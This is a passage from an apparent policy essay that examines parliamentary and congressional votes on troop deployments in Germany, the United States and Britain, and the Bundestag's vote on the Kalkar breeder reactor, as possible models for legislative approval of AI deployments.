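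The vote of November 2001 is harder to classify. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder wanted to send up to 3,900 soldiers to support the American campaign that followed the September 11 attacks. Some members of his SPD-Green coalition planned to vote no. The Christian Democrats favored the mission, so he could have won with their support, but he wanted a majority from the coalition itself. He therefore combined the request with a vote of confidence, so a defeat could bring down his government.

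Schröder won by 336 votes to 326, two more than he needed. Only four Greens voted against him. The Christian Democrats supported the mission but voted against it because they did not want to express confidence in Schröder. Members on both sides were voting on the government more than on the troops, as Brummer would expect. The Bundestag commission describes the vote of confidence as a strong means of getting a majority. Still, a chancellor would not risk his job if the Bundestag's approval were a formality, and few would take that risk more than once.

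Brummer's argument also fits poorly with events in the winter of 2024–25. Chancellor Olaf Scholz lost his majority when the FDP left the coalition in November 2024. With an election coming, his cabinet asked the Bundestag to renew several missions early, according to the German Federal Government's *German military deployments for peace and freedom extended* (2024). The Bundestag still extended missions, with votes from the opposition, because support for them reached well beyond the governing parties.

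The clearest evidence of bargaining is in the mandates themselves. The 2015 commission described several cases in which the mandates' limits affected what soldiers could do.

| Limit | What happened |
|---|---|
| Number of soldiers | In early 2011 the ceiling for Afghanistan left no room for German crews on NATO's AWACS radar planes. In March the government asked for a separate mandate, and the Bundestag approved it within days. |
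| Military capabilities | In 2007 the government went back to the Bundestag for permission to use Tornado reconnaissance jets in Afghanistan. |
| Area at sea | The first mandate against piracy covered waters up to 500 nautical miles off Somalia and its neighbors. When the pirates moved farther out, the government had to ask again. |
| Area on land | Until 2014, German soldiers in Afghanistan could work outside Kabul and the north only if the wider mission absolutely needed them. |

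Governments wrote these limits themselves, and cautious ministers might have written some of them without any vote. But the commission urged the government to use more of the freedom it already had when drafting requests, and observed that going back for a new mandate usually uses up political capital. Ministers who thought the vote was a formality would have had little reason to accept such tight limits, or to worry about asking again.

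The vague wording of the 2001 American authorization let presidents extend the war to new groups and countries without another vote, while the German government had to ask parliament again before it could add a type of aircraft.

The procedure has also stopped a few missions, mostly trivial ones. The government told the commission about cases, mainly short-notice inquiries from the United Nations, in which it had decided that a full parliamentary procedure wasn't worth the effort. In one case it wanted to send a single unarmed officer to the UN mission in Congo to assess how peacekeepers protected themselves against homemade bombs. Its lawyers thought he needed a mandate because the UN mission could use force, so the government didn't send him. The commission doubted that his work had much to do with armed operations. A vote on each AI deployment could similarly discourage small, useful projects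 while the government still sought approval for large ones.

Germany's absence from the Libyan war of 2011 is weaker evidence of parliamentary restraint than it seems, because the government had resolved to stay out whatever the Bundestag thought. It abstained when the UN Security Council authorized force, and when NATO began its air campaign, it withdrew German crews from the alliance's AWACS planes. Allies have doubted Germany's reliability ever since. The government never asked the Bundestag to approve a mission, and the Bundestag cannot start one by itself.

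On this evidence, the vote influences how Germany takes part in a mission more than whether it does. A determined government with a majority can send the troops it wants, but it has to state in advance how many, where and for how long, and keep to those limits.

Some of this would not carry over to AI in the United States. The president does not depend on a majority in Congress, and Congress often refuses what presidents want. A company asking for permission to release a model would be in an even weaker position, because no member's career depends on the outcome. Germany's rule has led to no refusals there, but it might lead to many in Washington. However, a mandate with precise limits and a one-year term could be just as useful in the United States.

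### The AWACS dispute

A government can also avoid a vote by denying that a mission is a deployment. Under the act, soldiers are on a deployment if they are involved in armed operations or such involvement "is to be expected". Preparation, planning and most humanitarian work do not count. The main dispute over what counts as a deployment began before the act existed and took five years to resolve. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 7 May 2008* (2008) describes the dispute.

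In February 2003 the United States was preparing to invade Iraq. Turkey, which borders Iraq, feared an attack and asked its NATO allies for help. NATO sent AWACS planes to watch Turkish airspace. These planes carry no weapons, but their radar has a range of at least 400 kilometers and their crews can direct fighter jets. About a third of the crew were German. Between February 26 and April 17 the planes flew 105 missions over Turkey, all with Germans on board.

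Schröder told the Bundestag that these were "routine flights" for strictly defensive surveillance and needed no vote. He had opposed the war, and asking for troops near Iraq would presumably have embarrassed his coalition. The FDP, then in opposition, replied that the planes could serve as a control center for air combat. On March 20, the day the invasion began, new rules of engagement allowed NATO forces in the area to attack any aircraft with recognizably hostile intent.

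That same day the FDP asked the Bundestag to demand a vote on the mission. The motion failed by 303 votes to 274, with six abstentions. The majority's refusal to insist on the Bundestag's own right to decide is about the best evidence there is for Brummer's view.

The FDP took the matter to the court. Its lawyers relied partly on the doctrine of essential matters, which the court had applied to nuclear power in Kalkar I. They argued that the executive alone could not make a decision as fateful as the use or threat of armed force. On March 25 the judges refused a temporary order. The planes returned home in April without having directed any combat, and no Iraqi aircraft had entered Turkish airspace.

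In May 2008 the court ruled that the government had violated the Bundestag's rights. It held that the Bundestag must consent if the circumstances of a mission create "a concrete expectation" that German soldiers will be involved in armed conflict. It doesn't matter that no fighting happened in the end, or whether the soldiers carry weapons. Someone whose reconnaissance directly guides an armed operation is already involved in it, according to a passage of the judgment quoted in *When Germany Sends Troops Abroad* (Brose 2013). The court also reserved the right to review fully whether a mission needs consent, so it does not have to defer to the government's assessment.

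The ruling came far too late to affect the flights over Turkey, but it changed the rules for later flights. When the government wanted to put German crews on AWACS planes over Afghanistan in 2009, it asked for the Bundestag's approval first.

Other borderline cases remain. Germany trained Somali soldiers in Uganda without a mandate, but the government began asking for one when the training moved to Somalia. NATO headquarters used to stay in one place, and the act's drafters exempted permanent staff there from the need for a vote. NATO has since decided that parts of these headquarters can move to a war zone, and it is unclear whether the exemption would still apply there. The Bundestag would have to vote even if a NATO ally were attacked, according to the research service, although in practice it would find it very hard to refuse.

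Any law that required a vote on AI deployments would lead to similar arguments. A developer could call a release a preview, and an agency could call its use of a system a pilot, much as Schröder called the flights routine. The FDP got a ruling because German law lets a parliamentary group sue to defend the Bundestag's rights even when the majority has voted the other way. If only the majority could sue, the government would have faced no legal challenge in March 2003. A law on AI would need to give the minority a similar right, and it would need a court that could rule in less than the five years the FDP waited.

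### Do parliaments with a veto send fewer troops?

Germany is only one country, and its history makes it unusually wary of war. But Brose found that in 18 of the 33 countries that belonged to NATO or the EU in 2013, the constitution or a statute gave parliament a part in decisions to send troops. In seven more, governments consulted parliament by custom.

No parliament votes on troop deployments nearly as often as the Bundestag. By early 2017 it had voted more than 140 times since the end of the Cold War, including 18 times on a single mission in Afghanistan. Spain's parliament, which gained a veto in 2005, voted no more than ten times in the following decade. Wagner attributes the gap mainly to the German practice of voting on small missions, on changes and on every renewal. In Austria a committee decides, so the full chamber never has to vote. A high number of votes therefore reflects a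 parliament's procedure more than its control over the government.

In *Bringing Democracy Back In* (2015), Sandra Dieterich, Hartwig Hummel and Stefan Marschall tested whether strong parliaments keep their countries out of wars. They graded the war powers of parliaments in 25 European countries and compared the grades with each country's involvement in the 2003 Iraq war. Countries whose parliaments had more power tended to be less involved.

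The study covers a single war, and one that most Europeans opposed. Members who listened to their voters had an unusually good reason to hold back, and a veto might make no difference to a popular mission. The cause could also run the other way, since a country that dislikes war is more likely to give its parliament a veto. Dirk Peters and Wolfgang Wagner surveyed the rules in 49 democracies from 1989 to 2004 in *Between Military Efficiency and Democratic Legitimacy* (2011). They found that several Central and Eastern European countries weakened their parliaments' powers around the time they joined NATO, apparently because their governments wanted to be able to join allied missions.

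Another complication is which parties are in power. In Germany the radical left opposes nearly all missions, and support increases from left to right. Wagner cites research that found a similar pattern in France, Spain and Britain, and earlier work that found right-wing governments got into more military disputes than left-wing ones. Unless a comparison accounts for the parties in power, a difference they caused may be mistaken for an effect of the veto.

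Turkey is a clearer test because its government and parliament disagreed. On March 1, 2003, just as the AWACS planes were starting work, the Turkish parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil. The government had asked for permission, and its party held about two thirds of the seats. The refusal prevented an American ground offensive from the north. Such votes are extremely rare, but they show that a majority does not always follow its government.

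Stephen Saideman and David Auerswald compared the restrictions, or caveats, that countries put on what their soldiers may do in joint operations. By Wagner's account, they found that countries with powerful parliaments demand caveats more often, because their governments make concessions to win broad majorities. The German mandates for Afghanistan, which set troop ceilings and regional limits, fit that finding well.

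## Votes avoided and votes lost: war powers in the United States and Britain

A German chancellor needs the Bundestag's approval to send soldiers into danger abroad, and the constitutional court enforces that requirement. American presidents and British prime ministers often deny that they need legislative approval. They have sought votes on some military operations, occasionally losing, and skipped them on others. Their record suggests that a vote restrains a leader mainly when the leader needs something from the legislature, such as money or continued support in office.

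### The War Powers Resolution

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto in November 1973, after years of war in Vietnam. It applies when a president, without authorization from Congress, sends forces into "hostilities" or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours. A 60-day clock starts when the president submits the report or, if there is no report, on the day it was due. If Congress hasn't authorized the operation by the end of the 60 days, the president must end it. The president can take up to 30 more days by certifying that the troops need the time to withdraw safely.

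On paper this rule is strong, because a war has to end if Congress deadlocks, whereas under the 2001 authorization it can continue.

The law also lets Congress order troops out at any time by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and the president can't veto. Most lawyers think *INS v. Chadha* (1983) made this part unenforceable. Congress responded by creating a fast track in the Senate for joint resolutions, which the president can veto. *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* (Anderson, 2026) explains that these procedures let members force votes their leaders would rather prevent, and that a measure needs only a simple majority to pass.

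The clock has rarely ended an operation, partly because presidents avoid starting it. The law requires reports in several situations, but only a report about hostilities starts the clock. So presidents usually write that they are reporting "consistent with" the law, without citing a section. A database of these reports, described in *Methodology*, held more than 120 by July 2025, and very few of them cited one. Up to 2012 only one report had cited the section on hostilities. It concerned the 1975 rescue of the crew of the merchant ship *Mayaguez*, an operation that had already ended.

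Congress enforced the War Powers Resolution once, over Lebanon. In 1983 the Reagan administration seemed to deny that American Marines in Lebanon were in hostilities, even after hostile fire had killed some of them. Congress passed a law declaring that the resolution's time limit had begun to run, and Reagan signed it. But the new law also allowed the mission to continue for 18 months. Reagan withdrew the Marines early in 1984, after a truck bomb had killed 241 American service members, so the deadline never took effect.

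### Libya in 2011

President Obama began bombing Libya in March 2011, with European and Arab allies, to protect civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's forces. Congress had not authorized the operation. When the 60 days ran out in May, American aircraft were still striking Libyan air defenses and other targets.

In June Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told the Senate that the deadline didn't apply because the strikes were not "hostilities". Executive Functions' *Trump’s Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy* summarizes his argument that the mission was limited, American forces faced little danger, the fighting was unlikely to escalate, and the military means were modest compared with a ground war like Vietnam. Koh added that Congress had never defined "hostilities" and had "no fixed view" of what the term covered. Senior lawyers at the Justice Department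 and the Pentagon had advised Obama that the strikes did count as hostilities, but he sided with Koh.

Koh was right that Congress had left "hostilities" undefined, and the Libyan campaign did cost no American lives in combat. But his test depends heavily on the danger to Americans, so a president with good enough drones could bomb a weak country for years without the bombing counting as hostilities. In the fall of 2025 the Trump administration's lawyers made a similar argument to Congress about its attacks on boats that it linked to drug trafficking. They said the attacks were not hostilities because the people on the boats couldn't endanger American forces. Representative Gregory Meeks objected in the House that Congress had never approved the strikes (Congressional Record (2025)). In December the House rejected his resolution to end them by 216 votes to 210.

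### Venezuela and Iran

In January 2026 American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid that surprised Congress. Five days later the Senate voted 52 to 47 to take up a resolution against further military action. Trump attacked the five Republicans who had supported it, and two of them changed sides. Republican leaders then argued that the resolution didn't qualify for fast-track consideration because no hostilities were under way. The Senate agreed by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie. A similar resolution failed in the House, 215 to 215.

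The war with Iran, which the United States and Israel began on February 28, was much larger. Executive Functions calls it the most consequential American military action without authorization from Congress since the Korean War. Trump reported it on March 2, so the deadline was May 1. On that day he told Congress that hostilities had "terminated", because the two sides had not exchanged fire since a ceasefire on April 7.

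The American navy was blockading Iranian ports at the time and had disabled an Iranian ship with gunfire on April 19. Three days after Trump's letter, the United States began an operation with 15,000 service members to help commercial ships through the Strait of Hormuz. Iranian forces reportedly attacked the operation more than ten times in its first two days.

*Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (Anderson, 2026) places the ceasefire argument in a long tradition. Reagan, Obama and Biden all treated long conflicts as a series of separate incidents, each with its own report and its own clock. Trump hadn't filed the separate reports this approach requires. The argument is also hard to square with the text of the law, which keeps the clock running while hostilities are imminent. The executive branch itself has long interpreted imminent hostilities to mean a serious risk to American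 forces from hostile fire, which a navy enforcing a blockade surely faces.

Still, Trump claimed to have obeyed the law, although he and other senior officials had called it unconstitutional. Anderson thinks presidents make such claims because openly defying the law would make a court or Congress more likely to act against them. So the deadline has some effect, though it falls far short of ending a war after 60 days.

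Opponents of the war used the special procedures to force repeated votes. By late November Congress had held 21, six in the House and 15 in the Senate, according to a New York Times count cited in Xinhua's *U.S. Senate Republicans block war powers resolution seeking to end Iran war* (2026). The early attempts all failed. Senator Susan Collins, a Republican facing re-election, changed sides at the end of April because of the 60-day limit, and others followed. In May the House's Republican leaders postponed a vote they seemed likely to lose, and the House held it two weeks later, when they lost.

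On June 23 the Senate passed the House's concurrent resolution directing Trump to withdraw American forces from the hostilities. Both chambers had passed similar joint resolutions on Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020, which Trump vetoed, but they had never before agreed on a concurrent resolution under the 1973 law. A White House official replied that the resolution had no legal force, that it had passed only because two Republicans were absent, and that the hostilities had already ended in April (Zengerle 2026, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*).

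The next day the Senate refused to take up a joint resolution, which would have been binding if it had become law. ARLnow's *S.J.Res. 185*, a vote-tracking page, gives the count. The House passed a second concurrent resolution in July, according to Roll Call's *Congress splits on two war powers resolution votes* (2026), and a third in September, but the Senate rejected both. CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support* reports that the second fell one vote short of a tie, with support from one new Republican. Project Euthyna's *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51* (2026) describes the defeat of the third.

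| Date in 2026 | Chamber | Resolution | For and against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 16 | House | Concurrent | 213–214 | Anderson |
| April 30 | Senate | Joint | 47–50 | Anderson |
| May 19 | Senate | Joint, first procedural step | 50–47 | ARLnow |
| June 3 | House | First concurrent resolution to pass | 215–208 | Anderson |
| June 23 | Senate | The same one | 50–48 | Zengerle |
| June 24 | Senate | The joint resolution from May, next step | 47–50 | ARLnow |
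| July 23 | House | Second concurrent resolution to pass | 214–208 | Roll Call |
| September 24 | Senate | The same one | 49–50 | CBS News |
| November 19 | Senate | Third concurrent resolution, passed by the House in September | 48–51 | Project Euthyna |

These votes did not end the war. *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War* (Hurowitz, 2026) reports that at the end of August the two sides were exchanging fire again, Iran was keeping the Strait of Hormuz shut, and the American blockade was still in place. Senator Tim Kaine told the Senate that by November the war had killed dozens of American troops.

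Voters still seem to have held Republicans responsible for the war. The party lost both chambers in the midterm elections on November 3, and many prominent Republicans conceded that the war had contributed. It is hard to know how much the recorded votes mattered, because people angry about the war and the price of oil could have blamed the president's party without knowing how its members had voted. Two weeks after the election, all but three Republican senators still voted against ending the war.

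Lawfare's *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* points out that the Democrats who take over in January will still be unable to override a veto. They will have to attach limits to legislation that the president needs. Opponents of American involvement in Yemen did this after Trump's 2019 veto, and he accepted some restrictions in later defense bills to get the funding and powers he wanted.

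### Britain's convention

In Britain, the power to go to war is part of the royal prerogative, the powers that once belonged to the monarch and that ministers now exercise. No law requires ministers to consult Parliament. They are expected to do so only by convention, a political custom that courts don't enforce and that each government interprets for itself.

Britain's convention that the House of Commons should debate military action before it begins dates mainly from the invasion of Iraq. On March 18, 2003, Prime Minister Tony Blair asked the Commons to approve the war and won by 412 votes to 149. An amendment saying the case for war was not proven had failed earlier that evening, although 139 members of Blair's Labour Party supported it. The invasion began two days later. Tens of thousands of British troops were already in the Gulf, so a refusal would have been very awkward.

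In 2011 the British government acknowledged that a convention had developed under which the Commons should have an opportunity to debate the matter before troops were committed, except in an emergency. The wording covered only a debate, and people came to expect a vote only because of later practice. That March, the Commons voted 557 to 13 to approve Britain's part in the bombing of Libya, two days after the strikes had started.

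The convention's hardest test came in August 2013, after a chemical attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Prime Minister David Cameron recalled the Commons from its summer break to support a military response in principle, and promised a second vote before British forces took part. He lost by 285 votes to 272, after 30 Conservatives and nine of their Liberal Democrat coalition partners voted against him. Many members remembered that the intelligence about Iraqi weapons had been wrong.

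The result did not legally bind Cameron, but he told the House at once that he would accept it. Two days later Obama announced that he would ask Congress to authorize American strikes. Support in Congress looked doubtful. It never held a full vote because Russia and the United States arranged for Syria to give up its declared chemical weapons.

Cameron's response was very different from Trump's in June 2026, although neither vote was binding. A prime minister who ignored the Commons on a war could soon face a vote of no confidence, whereas Congress can remove a president only through impeachment.

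In April 2018 Prime Minister Theresa May joined American and French strikes on Syria after another chemical attack. Parliament was on its Easter break and due back two days later, but May didn't recall it. She told members afterward that the strikes had needed speed and secrecy, that she could not have shared all the intelligence with them, and that the action was limited. But a week had passed between the chemical attack and the strikes, and Cameron had held a vote after a similar interval in 2013. May could probably have held one too, though doing so would have warned Syria and risked a defeat like Cameron's.

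Since then governments have relied on the exceptions more than the rule. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak ordered attacks on the Houthis in Yemen in January 2024 without a prior vote. Keir Starmer had promised in 2020 to require the Commons' consent by law, but as prime minister he approved another attack on the Houthis in 2025, again without a vote. No such law appears to have been passed. The convention has practically disappeared for short air strikes, but it may still apply to a long, planned campaign like the one against the Islamic State, which the Commons approved for Iraq in 2014 and for Syria in 2015.

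### Keeping an action below the threshold

British ministers have made arguments similar to Koh's reading of "hostilities". British pilots serving with allied forces took part in air strikes in Syria before the Commons approved strikes there in December 2015. Ministers said this was not a British operation because the pilots were under allied command. In Germany, Gerhard Schröder made a similar argument when he claimed that the AWACS missions over Turkey were routine flights.

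Defenders of executive discretion reply that Congress and Parliament left these terms vague on purpose, and that a rule designed for Vietnam shouldn't cover every rescue or single air strike. That seems reasonable for small operations. They can also point to decades of precedent that Congress knew about and tolerated. But each precedent makes it easier to stretch these terms further. The Iran letter relied on ideas that earlier presidents had developed for much smaller conflicts.

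A more precise definition of "hostilities" would help, but legislators may also prefer a narrow reading, even though the rule protects their own power. In January 2026, senators avoided voting on the Venezuela resolution itself on the grounds that there were no "hostilities" there.

### Speed and secrecy

The raid on Maduro is the best example for opponents of prior votes. He would have learned from a public debate that American forces might be coming, and some of them would probably have been killed. May made a similar argument about Syria, but it was weaker because Trump had already threatened missile strikes in public.

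These reasons justify acting before a vote but not skipping the vote altogether. Germany's emergency rule and the American 60-day clock both provide for a later vote, and by May 2026 nothing about the Iran war was too sudden or too secret for Congress to debate.

Executive branch lawyers would answer that even a later vote can do harm. After the Senate's vote in June, Trump complained that its supporters had given "comfort" to Iran and made his job harder while he was negotiating. An enemy may hold out longer if it expects Congress to end the war. But that objection applies equally to any public opposition during a war, and to an election.

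### Legislators who would rather not vote

A recorded vote on a war is risky for the legislator who casts it. Hillary Clinton's 2002 vote to authorize the invasion of Iraq hurt her badly in the 2008 presidential primaries against Barack Obama, who had opposed the war. Members who avoid voting, a tactic political scientists call blame avoidance, can criticize the war if it goes badly and praise it if it goes well.

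On a single day in April 1999, during the Kosovo war, the US House of Representatives refused to declare war, refused to order the troops out, and split 213 to 213 on whether to support the air campaign. It later voted to fund the campaign. In June 2011 it rejected an authorization for the Libya operation by 295 votes to 123, then rejected a bill to restrict the operation's funding by 238 to 180. Some members had principled reasons for each vote, but the House as a whole took no responsibility for continuing or stopping either war.

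The Iran votes partly fit this pattern. Support in the Senate fell from 50 votes for the symbolic resolution on June 23 to 47 for the binding one the next day, though absences could explain some of the three-vote difference. Absences mattered in July, when two Republicans who had supported similar measures, Lisa Murkowski and Rand Paul, missed a procedural vote, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

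Defenders of the executive say that Congress can always stop a war by refusing to pay for it, so its silence is a form of consent. In *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, Finucane and Bridgeman (2026) criticize the president but also see funding as the real source of Congress's power. But members find it hard to deny money to troops who are already fighting, and some judges have treated that funding as permission for the war.

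Congress's silence also has legal consequences. Executive branch lawyers argue that presidents may use force for important national interests as long as the operation isn't long and dangerous enough to be a "war" in the constitutional sense. They base this partly on two centuries in which presidents did so and Congress rarely objected. Anderson notes that even a resolution without legal force weakens that argument, because it is hard to claim Congress acquiesced when majorities in both chambers voted against the war.

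The best argument for the War Powers Resolution's fast-track procedures is that, although they didn't stop the war with Iran, they forced members of Congress to take a position 21 times and gave Republicans like Collins a reason to oppose a president of their own party without condemning the war itself.

### Courts that decline to rule

American courts have never enforced the 60-day limit. When members of Congress sued over Kosovo, a federal appeals court held in 2000 that they had no standing to sue because they hadn't suffered the kind of personal injury required. Another court dismissed a similar case over Libya in 2011. British judges have been at least as cautious. In December 2002 the High Court refused to decide whether a United Nations resolution allowed an invasion of Iraq.

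Judges give respectable reasons for this. They can't easily assess military facts, a ruling in the middle of a war could put soldiers at risk, and a legislature that disapproves has its own ways to resist. Several American judges have said they might intervene if Congress clearly opposed the president, but that they won't act in its place.

The June 2026 resolution makes that answer less convincing. Anderson also points to a 2012 Supreme Court decision holding that judges must decide whether a president has broken a statute, even in foreign affairs. He thinks soldiers facing deployment would have a better chance of establishing standing than members of Congress. But soldiers who sue risk their careers, and the military can end such a case by reassigning them. Meeks has proposed that the House itself sue, and the National Iranian American Council's political arm filed its own case in September.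 Executive Functions is more pessimistic and predicts that the courts will stay out.

The German court's ruling on the AWACS flights suggests that judges can decide such questions without taking over military strategy, although the ruling came five years late.

### Which of these problems depend on war

Speed and secrecy matter most in war, where a public debate warns the enemy, though officials could make similar claims about a classified AI system or an urgent defense against a cyberattack. The courts' caution also comes largely from war and foreign policy. A company whose product the government had blocked would have an obvious injury to sue over, while members of the public who objected to an approval might still lack standing. Narrow definitions and blame avoidance would arise wherever a vote depends on a defined threshold. If a law required a vote on every new model trained with computing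 above a set limit, developers would have good reason to stay just below it or to call a new model an update. Legislators might accept those descriptions without much argument, since voting to release a dangerous model or to block a useful one could ruin a career.

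## Parliaments that voted on single nuclear reactors

Votes on nuclear reactors are a closer precedent for commercial AI than votes on war, which involve secrecy, foreign enemies and judges who are reluctant to intervene. Reactors are civilian products whose worst accidents are rare, severe and hard for a layperson to assess. Germany, Finland and Switzerland have all held parliamentary votes on individual plants. The Bundestag approved a reactor that never went into operation. The Finnish parliament rejected one that the government wanted and later approved three others, one of which has been built.

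### The Kalkar reservation

In August 1978 the German constitutional court ruled in Kalkar I that parliament did not have to vote on the SNR-300 fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. Four months later the Bundestag voted on it anyway, because the governing coalition of SPD and FDP was divided. Marth (1992), a manager who worked on the project, reports in *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte* that six FDP members planned to vote against further construction. They agreed to abstain only after three FDP ministers threatened to resign.

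On December 14, 1978, the Bundestag resolved that construction should continue, but it expected to decide again before the reactor started, after a debate on fundamental questions. According to the resolution's text, in the Bundestag's *Bericht der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik“* (1980), finishing the prototype would let a later parliament decide about breeders with better knowledge and precise criteria.

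The Bundestag stated this condition, the "political reservation", as an expectation in a resolution on energy policy and did not amend the Atomic Energy Act. The reactor therefore needed two separate permissions. The Bundestag had to lift its reservation, and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, which administered the act for the federal government, had to license each stage of construction and then operation.

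The compromise let a divided coalition postpone the decision. But it also made a later refusal more expensive, because the builders kept spending in the meantime.

To prepare for the second vote, the Bundestag unanimously set up an inquiry commission in March 1979. It had seven members of parliament and eight outside experts, and a ninth expert joined when a new Bundestag revived the commission in 1981. The parties nominated the experts and deliberately chose people who disagreed. The first chair, Reinhard Ueberhorst of the SPD, asked supporters of nuclear power to help plan an energy supply without it, and asked opponents to name technical conditions under which they would accept it.

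In June 1980 the commission accepted the SNR-300 breeder as a research project but said it was too early to recommend starting it. The commission decided that the breeder must be no more dangerous than a modern pressurized water reactor, a type already in use in Germany, and chose the Biblis B plant for the comparison. It asked for two studies to find out whether the breeder met this standard.

### Two studies and a team of critics

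One study reviewed the scientific literature on the worst accident a breeder reactor could have. The chain reaction in a pressurized water reactor dies down when the reactor loses its coolant, but in a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, like the SNR-300, the power can surge if the core loses coolant or is squeezed together. If the reactor does not shut down in time, the surge can destroy the core and hit the surrounding vessel like an explosion. Engineers call this a Bethe-Tait accident, after the physicists who analyzed it in 1956.

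The designers had built the SNR-300 to withstand a blow of 370 megajoules, the energy of nearly 90 kilograms of TNT. The Karlsruhe nuclear research center, where the German breeder project had begun, concluded that a stronger blow was practically impossible. Hans Bethe wrote to the commission that his early paper had been "far too conservative" and that he had great confidence in the Karlsruhe group's conclusions.

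For the other study, which estimated the overall risk from accidents, the commission wanted scientists with opposing views to take part. The research ministry hired GRS, Germany's reactor safety organization, and GRS subcontracted part of the work to a group of critics under the physicist Jochen Benecke. The Bundestag's *Zwischenbericht und Empfehlungen der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik“* (1982) records that the two teams' results differed by orders of magnitude.

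GRS found that an accident that destroyed the core was less likely at Kalkar than a core meltdown was at Biblis B. It estimated the chance of a blow of more than 370 megajoules at about one in 100 million per year. Even after such a blow, it expected no early deaths and fewer late cancers than in the worst case at Biblis. The critics thought such accidents were far more likely and that one could kill 2.7 million people and permanently contaminate an area twice the size of North Rhine-Westphalia.

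Supporters of the reactor on the commission found serious faults in the critics' work. The critics had assumed that every accident that destroyed the core would immediately breach the outer containment. They had multiplied by ten the accepted figure for how much plutonium the gut absorbs, and by five the figure for the harm done by alpha radiation. In one place they had confused a diameter with a radius. They gave no probabilities for the disasters they described, so nobody could compare their results with the figures for Biblis.

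GRS's numbers were less reliable than they looked, however. According to Marth, GRS used the judgment of 15 experts and institutions to estimate how often a blow would exceed the design limit. GRS itself warned that its results were less certain than those for Biblis because the SNR-300 was a prototype.

The commission had little time to sort this out. GRS delivered its report in April 1982, but the critics delivered theirs in two parts, on September 6 and 13. The commission's deadline was September 23, which the Bundestag had extended from the end of July. Seven commission members concluded that the attempt to involve critical scientists had failed. A fairer conclusion might be that the attempt needed more time, an agreed set of assumptions, and a requirement that both teams state probabilities.

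### Eleven to five

The commission voted 11 to 5 to recommend that the Bundestag lift the reservation. The majority found that the plant's risk was in the same range as that of reactors already running. It wanted the operators to start the plant in stages and train their staff with particular care.

Much of the disagreement was about what risk means. The majority mostly used the engineers' definition, in which risk is the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage it does:

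*R = p × d*

By this measure, an accident a hundred times worse adds no more risk if it is also a hundred times rarer. The minority replied that nobody knew *p*. GRS had left out sabotage, war and unplanned interventions by plant staff, and it had studied an improved version of the reactor instead of the one then being licensed. The minority argued that if the probability was unknown, the worst possible damage had to count separately, and that this damage was considerably greater at Kalkar.

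The minority was right that multiplying a large number by an unknown one settles nothing. But nobody could put a probability on sabotage at Biblis either, and parliament had accepted reactors of that kind. The minority replied that those reactors were useful enough to justify their risk, while the SNR-300 was not. It argued that Germany no longer needed the SNR-300 for its energy supply, that the costs had grown enormously, and that the country could keep the option of building breeders without it.

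The majority refused to discuss any of this. It set aside the cost of the reactor and the general case for breeders because the Bundestag had asked for a recommendation on safety. The majority read the commission's instructions correctly, but this left parliament repeating the work of the licensing authority, whose care the majority itself praised. Only the Bundestag could decide whether the reactor was still worth having, and its commission did not advise it on that.

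The wider questions were supposed to come later, but an early election cut the commission's work short, according to its closing report, the Bundestag's *Bericht der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik“* (1983). Two years later, the governing parties argued that a new commission was unnecessary because there would be nothing to decide until the prototypes were running, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Forschung und Technologie* (1985).

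Six of the nine outside experts supported the reactor, as did five of the seven members of parliament. Several experts were judging their own work. Wolf Häfele had led the German breeder project from its start in 1960, Adolf Birkhofer was in charge of the GRS study, and Wolfgang Stoll ran Alkem, a company that made fuel for the reactor. Günter Altner, on the opposing side, came from an ecological institute with roots in the anti-nuclear movement. In a small field, a legislature that wants experts on a technology will often have to choose among people who have built it or campaigned against it.

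Two supporters, the SPD member of parliament Peter Reuschenbach and the trade unionist Alois Pfeiffer, acknowledged in writing, separately from the others, that their position included some subjective judgment and a willingness to take risks. They called both risk studies valuable, including the one their allies had dismissed.

Before the Bundestag voted, the FDP left its coalition with the SPD, and Helmut Kohl became chancellor on October 1, 1982, leading a coalition of Christian Democrats and the FDP. On December 3, the new majority lifted the reservation. Most of the SPD voted against lifting it, although some members who had always favored the breeder stayed away.

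The SPD probably changed its mind more because it lost power than because of the risk studies. In July 1982 Andreas von Bülow, then the SPD research minister, cited extra money for advanced reactors as proof of how much the government valued them. A few months later, out of office, he told the magazine *Der Spiegel* that Germany should mothball them. The Greens' votes on sending troops abroad also changed when the party moved from opposition into government.

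### Why the reactor never ran

The builders finished quickly once they had the permits and the money. About 3,300 people were working on the site in 1983, and construction formally ended in May 1985 with the cooling circuits full of sodium.

That same month the SPD won an absolute majority in North Rhine-Westphalia, so a party that had turned against the reactor now controlled the authority that licensed it. The state had already granted 17 partial permits, about a dozen of them while Friedhelm Farthmann was the responsible minister. Farthmann, who now led the SPD group in the state parliament, said the party would go to court if necessary until the breeder died a gentle death.

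The federal government's expert bodies disagreed with the state. In early April 1986, the Reactor Safety Commission and the Radiation Protection Commission both voted in favor, as Morgenstern (1987) reports in *Kalkar Nuclear Power Plant (SNR-300)*. Only the nuclear licenses were still missing when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on April 26. In August the SPD resolved to take Germany out of nuclear power within ten years.

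Marth says the project ended for political reasons. An insider could be expected to think so, but Farthmann's remark supports him. The state also had technical objections. It cited 1984 calculations by two critics of the reactor, who found that a Bethe-Tait accident could release much more energy than the permits assumed. Researchers at Karlsruhe attributed that result to numerical errors, and the critics never published their work in a form that other specialists could check.

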